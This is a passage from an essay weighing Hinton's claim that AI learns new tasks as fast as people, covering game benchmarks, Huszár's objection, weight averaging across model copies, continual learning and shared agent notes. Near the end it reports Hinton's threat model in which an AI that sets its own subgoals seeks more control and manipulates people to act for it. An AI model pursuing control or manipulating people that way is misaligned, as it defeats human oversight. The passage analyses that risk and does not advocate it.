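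ARC-AGI-3 also counts only actions within the game and leaves out a system's earlier experience. Under Chollet's definition, a system is less intelligent if it needs more experience to reach the same skill. Astra can therefore beat people on the benchmark without being more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because its score doesn't account for its pretraining.

### A second set of new games

If companies had trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, we would expect them to do worse on games of a different kind. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a check with 20 text games from October 2026, whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Players had five rounds of each normal game and ten of each hard one. Between 21 and 30 people played each game, and the published human figures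 cover only the top players, ranked by each person's highest score.

| Player | Highest score | Average score | Points gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Best three people | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Best five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |

The best person improved about 16% faster than Qwen, the fastest-improving model, but all three models improved faster than the average of the best five people. Those five were roughly the top fifth of players, so the models probably also learned faster than a typical player, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. An MIT undergraduate might well be among the top five.

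The models' gains seem to come from experience. When Opus 5 kept nothing between rounds, its scores fell slightly over the rounds. When it could keep files and run calculations, it gained about 21 points between the early and late rounds.

Li and colleagues also found some advantages for people. The best human players tried more varied strategies, while models tended to settle on one that partly worked. In a game about a haunted inn, a model learned which rooms were safe for which guests but assigned them without planning ahead, leaving a later guest with nowhere to stay. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (August 2026) also reports that language agents' gains over repeated games were noisier and less durable than people's.

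The table below shows how the main comparisons bear on the three readings of Hinton's claim: that pretrained models learn every new task as fast as people, that they learn some new tasks as fast as people, and that they come much closer to human speed than untrained networks do.

| Task | What was equal | Who learned faster, and by how much | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple video games, untrained networks (*PlayTrain*, 2026) | The score to reach | People, by roughly 500 to 40,000 times on two games | Smaller gap: shows how large the old gap is |
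| 3D object puzzles, AdA (2023) | Number of trials | About even, with AdA slightly ahead in early trials | Some tasks, though AdA is not a language model |
| Translating Kalamang (2023–24) | Study material | The person in 2023; about even into Kalamang in 2024 (final skill only) | Some tasks |
| Twenty Questions (2025) | 20 rounds | All eight people earned more than Claude | Every task: counts against it for 2025 models |
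| Ten unfamiliar games (*Language and Experience*, 2025) | Ten lives per game | People: nine games solved, against at most one level per game | Every task: counts against it for 2025 models |
| ARC-AGI-3 (September 2026) | First attempt, no instructions | GPT-6 Astra, with about half the actions | Some tasks: strong support |
| Text games with hidden rules (Li and colleagues, October 2026) | Five or ten rounds | The best person, by about 16% over the best model; three models beat the top five's average | Smaller gap: strong support. Every task: counts against it if the standard is the best person |

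## How much does his warning about AI depend on the claim?

Hinton warns that AI may become much more intelligent than people and then escape their control. "How do we survive that?" he asked in May 2023, in a remark Fortune reprinted. By his own account, he came to this worry through work on energy use rather than through the claim about fast learning.

### How he changed his mind

In February 2022 Hinton told the psychologist Stephen Hanson, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), that he had spent a long time trying to work out how the brain could do backpropagation. He still thought it was possible, arguing that if a stem cell can turn into an eyeball or a tooth, it could surely turn into something that does backpropagation. But he was "beginning to think it's probably not" what the brain uses. One difficulty was that networks that learn from sequences such as video have to send corrections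 backwards through time, and Hinton saw no way for a brain to do that while processing what the eyes were seeing in real time.

If the brain doesn't learn by backpropagation, its method could be better or worse. According to Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, so his doubt in 2022 that the brain uses backpropagation presumably didn't alarm him. A year later he still doubted it, but he now suspected that backpropagation was the better method.

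In between, Hinton, at Google, was thinking about how to run neural networks on analogue hardware, which needs far less power than digital chips. In such hardware a weight can be the conductance of a tiny component, and the electric current does the multiplication. But no two pieces are quite alike, so weights that work in one won't work properly in another. Hinton called this kind of computation "mortal" in the abstract of a lecture he gave in Cambridge that May (CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023)), because the knowledge dies with the machine. A newer machine can learn it only by imitating the older one's outputs, which is slow, and brains have the same problem.

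Digital computers use more power than brains, but any number of them can run the same weights. On the MIT panel that CBMM recorded, Hinton described an "epiphany" he had that spring, that digital networks that use backpropagation and run as identical copies might be a better form of intelligence than ours, one that needed too much energy to evolve on its own. GPT-4's performance made the idea more plausible. It was then OpenAI's newest model, and Brown reports Hinton saying in May that such models were starting to do common-sense reasoning.

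This story does not involve learning from a few examples. In the panel speech, Hinton made the comparison with the MIT undergraduate only after describing the epiphany, and introduced it as "one other thing" that AI had taught us.

### Knowledge per connection

On stage in May 2023, Hinton gave two main reasons for thinking that digital intelligence might be better. One was that GPT-4 holds perhaps 1,000 times as much knowledge as a person, with about a hundredth as many connections. That works out to 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

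Nobody has measured how much a person knows, so the figure of 1,000 is a guess, although few of us could match GPT-4 on facts. The bigger problem is that a brain may not need to store knowledge compactly. Hinton made this point in the 2022 interview, where he estimated that the brain has at least 10,000 connections for each time a person's eyes come to rest on something. He had successfully trained a network to read handwritten digits at roughly the brain's ratio, using something like half a billion weights for 60,000 images. A learner with that many connections for each experience doesn't have to use them efficiently, so its low knowledge per connection doesn't show that it learns badly.

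A critic could accept Hinton's figures and reply that people still learn more from each experience, and that this is what matters when something new happens. The few-shot claim is an answer to this objection. If a pretrained model also needs only a handful of examples, people lose the advantage they seemed to have left. If it needs many more, models still know more, but people learn new things from fewer examples.

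By Hinton's own numbers, the human lead may be modest, at least for facts. He has said that a model gets thousands of times as much experience as a person. If it ends up knowing 1,000 times as much, it learns somewhat less from each experience than a person does. If it reads 10,000 times as many words as a person, as Ganguli estimates, it learns about a tenth as much from each word. This calculation is crude because it combines guesses from different occasions, and knowing facts is not the same as picking up a new skill.

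### Ten thousand copies

The other reason was that copies of a model can pool what they learn. If 10,000 identical copies train on different material, each computes how its weights should change, and every copy then applies the average of those changes. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from all 10,000 sets. Hinton compared this with a doctor who had seen 100 million patients and would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss.

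He told Mitchell that copies of a model with a trillion weights share on the order of a trillion bits at a time, while a human sentence carries perhaps a hundred. He expected this advantage to matter even more for AI agents that act in the real world. A computer can process stored images quickly, but it can't make people answer their messages faster, so extra experience has to come from running more copies.

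The trillion bits, though, measure how much the copies can send, and a copy can't usefully send more than it has learned. If one copy learned almost nothing from a long conversation, it has almost nothing from that conversation to pass on to the other 9,999.

### Huszár's objection

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, raised this problem in a blog post, *Mortal Komputation*, on 30 May 2023, five days after Hinton lectured at the university. He argued that Hinton's point about copies holds only if each copy learns about as much from an interaction as a person does.

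His example was a rule about word order. A person can hear the rule once and apply it from then on, including in new sentences. To get the same result from a language model of the time, users had to either fine-tune it on many examples of the rule or state the rule in every prompt.

In-context learning changes no weights, so copies of a model have no weight updates to average. Fine-tuning produces updates they can share, but it takes many examples. Hinton's argument from copies is strongest if learning is both quick and stored in the weights. If by "few-shot learning" he meant in-context learning, his claim could be entirely true without answering Huszár's objection.

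### Can the weights learn quickly too?

That September, Howard and Whitaker reported some evidence that language models can learn from a single example. Their fine-tuned model seemed to memorise exam questions after seeing them once. Its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, fell abruptly from 0.8 to 0.5 when it began its second pass through the questions, and from 0.5 to under 0.2 when it began its third. The loss hardly improved during the rest of either pass.

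So a single example can leave a lasting trace in the weights, which goes some way against Huszár. But his person could also apply the rule to new sentences, whereas in one of the runs the loss on unseen questions got worse while the model was growing more confident about the ones it had memorised. (In another, its accuracy on unseen questions kept rising, but that was after training on a big dataset.)

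Howard and Whitaker also worried that fast learning could do damage. A model trained on ten examples of a common pattern might learn a single exception too strongly. They pointed to a version of Meta's Llama model that fine-tuning made better at code but much worse at everything else, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Continual learning, which means taking in new knowledge over time without losing the old, remains a problem for language models. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, listed it among the fundamental challenges that the models still faced. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, they wrote that models "remain largely static" after release. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form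 new ones. The model has what it learned in training and what is in the current conversation, but nothing carries over to the next conversation.

Their remedy is a period of "sleep" between uses. Some parts of their network update often and others rarely. In the first stage of sleep, the system switches on spare weights in a slower part and trains the enlarged network to reproduce the smaller one's knowledge. The new knowledge goes into new weights, so it disturbs the old ones less. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model generates practice material about what it has recently learned and trains on it. Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped in several tests, including learning new facts and few-shot learning. A method like this would turn what a model learns quickly in context into lasting changes to its weights. If it worked for the largest models, and for many copies at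 once, it would largely answer Huszár.

Companies can already do something similar by pretraining again on a larger dataset that includes the new material. Behrouz and colleagues consider this effective but too expensive to do often. Every copy of the new model then has the new knowledge, perhaps months after a user first typed it into the old one. Hinton's description of copies pooling their weight changes fits training well and helps explain how GPT-4 came to know so much, but it poorly describes what most copies do after release, when they talk to millions of people and their weights stay the same.

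### Notes instead of weights

Copies can also share what they learn by writing it down, which requires no change to the weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes collections of files that several agents can share, so that one agent can use what another has learned. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduces a scheduled process that Anthropic, like the Google researchers, calls dreaming. The process searches past sessions and stored notes for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the notes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers had to request access when the feature came out in May.

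Notes easily handle Huszár's example. One copy of the model is told the word-order rule and writes it in a shared file, which the other copies read before they start work. Every prompt still needs the reminder, but no person has to supply it. The copies are also communicating in sentences, which Hinton considers the slow, human way to share knowledge, though a model can read a long file far faster than a person can.

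Skills that nobody can put into words are harder to share through notes. Hinton told Hanson that when he asks people to explain how they recognise a handwritten 2, he then finds a 2 that violates their explanation, such as one with a vertical tail. They can read the digit without knowing how they do it. A copy that had learned a skill like this might have nothing useful to write in the file, but it could still pass on its weight changes. Notes can probably capture much of what an agent learns in an office, such as who approves which invoices, but less of what a robot learns about picking up wet glasses.

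### How slowly can each copy learn?

Huszár's condition, that a copy should learn about as much per interaction as a person, is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose *N* copies each learn a fraction *f* of what a person would learn from the same experience. If each copy has one experience, and so does the person, then

total learned by the copies ÷ amount learned by the person = *N* × *f*.

If 10,000 copies each learn a thousandth as much as a person, together they learn ten times as much as the person (10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10). They match the person when *f* is 1/10,000. The rough estimate of *f* from word counts is a tenth, which is a thousand times higher.

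The formula assumes that the copies' experiences don't overlap. In practice, thousands of them may be helping people with the same tax form. If only 5% of what each copy learns is new to the group, the total in the example falls from 10 to 0.5, and the person again learns more than the copies do together.

Averaging weight changes across copies dilutes what is learned from rare experiences. If a fact appears in the data of only one copy out of 10,000, averaging divides the resulting weight change by 10,000. Engineers can compensate by taking larger steps, but steps that are too large make training unstable. Hinton said at EmTech that whenever one copy learns anything, "all the others know it". That is less reliable for these rare facts, which are the ones most valuable to share.

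The choice to compare the copies with one person also matters. Ten thousand people would together learn a thousand times as much as the copies in the example. But they would have to share it by talking and writing, and no one person would ever know all of it, whereas every copy has everything the group has learned.

### What is left of the warning

If the few-shot claim is false, most of Hinton's case for superhuman AI still stands. The comparison of knowledge doesn't rely on it, and the argument from copies requires only that each copy isn't hopelessly slow and that the lessons get into the weights or the notes. A system that learns inefficiently can also surpass people if it can easily get more practice. In the StarTalk interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton described how Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo produced its own training data by playing against itself, and became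 far better than any person. It played many more games than any human could in a lifetime.

If people do learn more from each experience, the warning would be weaker for situations that are new and rare. An unprecedented diplomatic crisis provides only one set of events to learn from, so ten thousand copies of a model would all be watching the same thing. People might keep an advantage in such situations for some time. That would be a reason to expect AI to overtake us later in some areas, but I doubt anyone would find the delay very reassuring.

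Greater ability doesn't by itself make an AI hostile or impossible to control, and Hinton adds separate steps to reach that conclusion. At EmTech he said his big worry was that someone would give AI the ability to set its own subgoals. It would then realise that more control helps with almost any other goal, and it could manipulate people into acting for it. These steps depend little on how many examples the AI needs to learn a new task. Someone could believe that models learn as fast as undergraduates and still expect engineers to control them.

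Hinton told Mitchell that AI might have control and still not want to replace us. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and it took a great deal of evolution to make the mother care. He wants research institutes in different countries to look for ways to make AI care more about people than about itself, and to share what they find. He thinks governments would agree because these methods should be largely separate from the ones that make AI smarter, which no country will want to give away.
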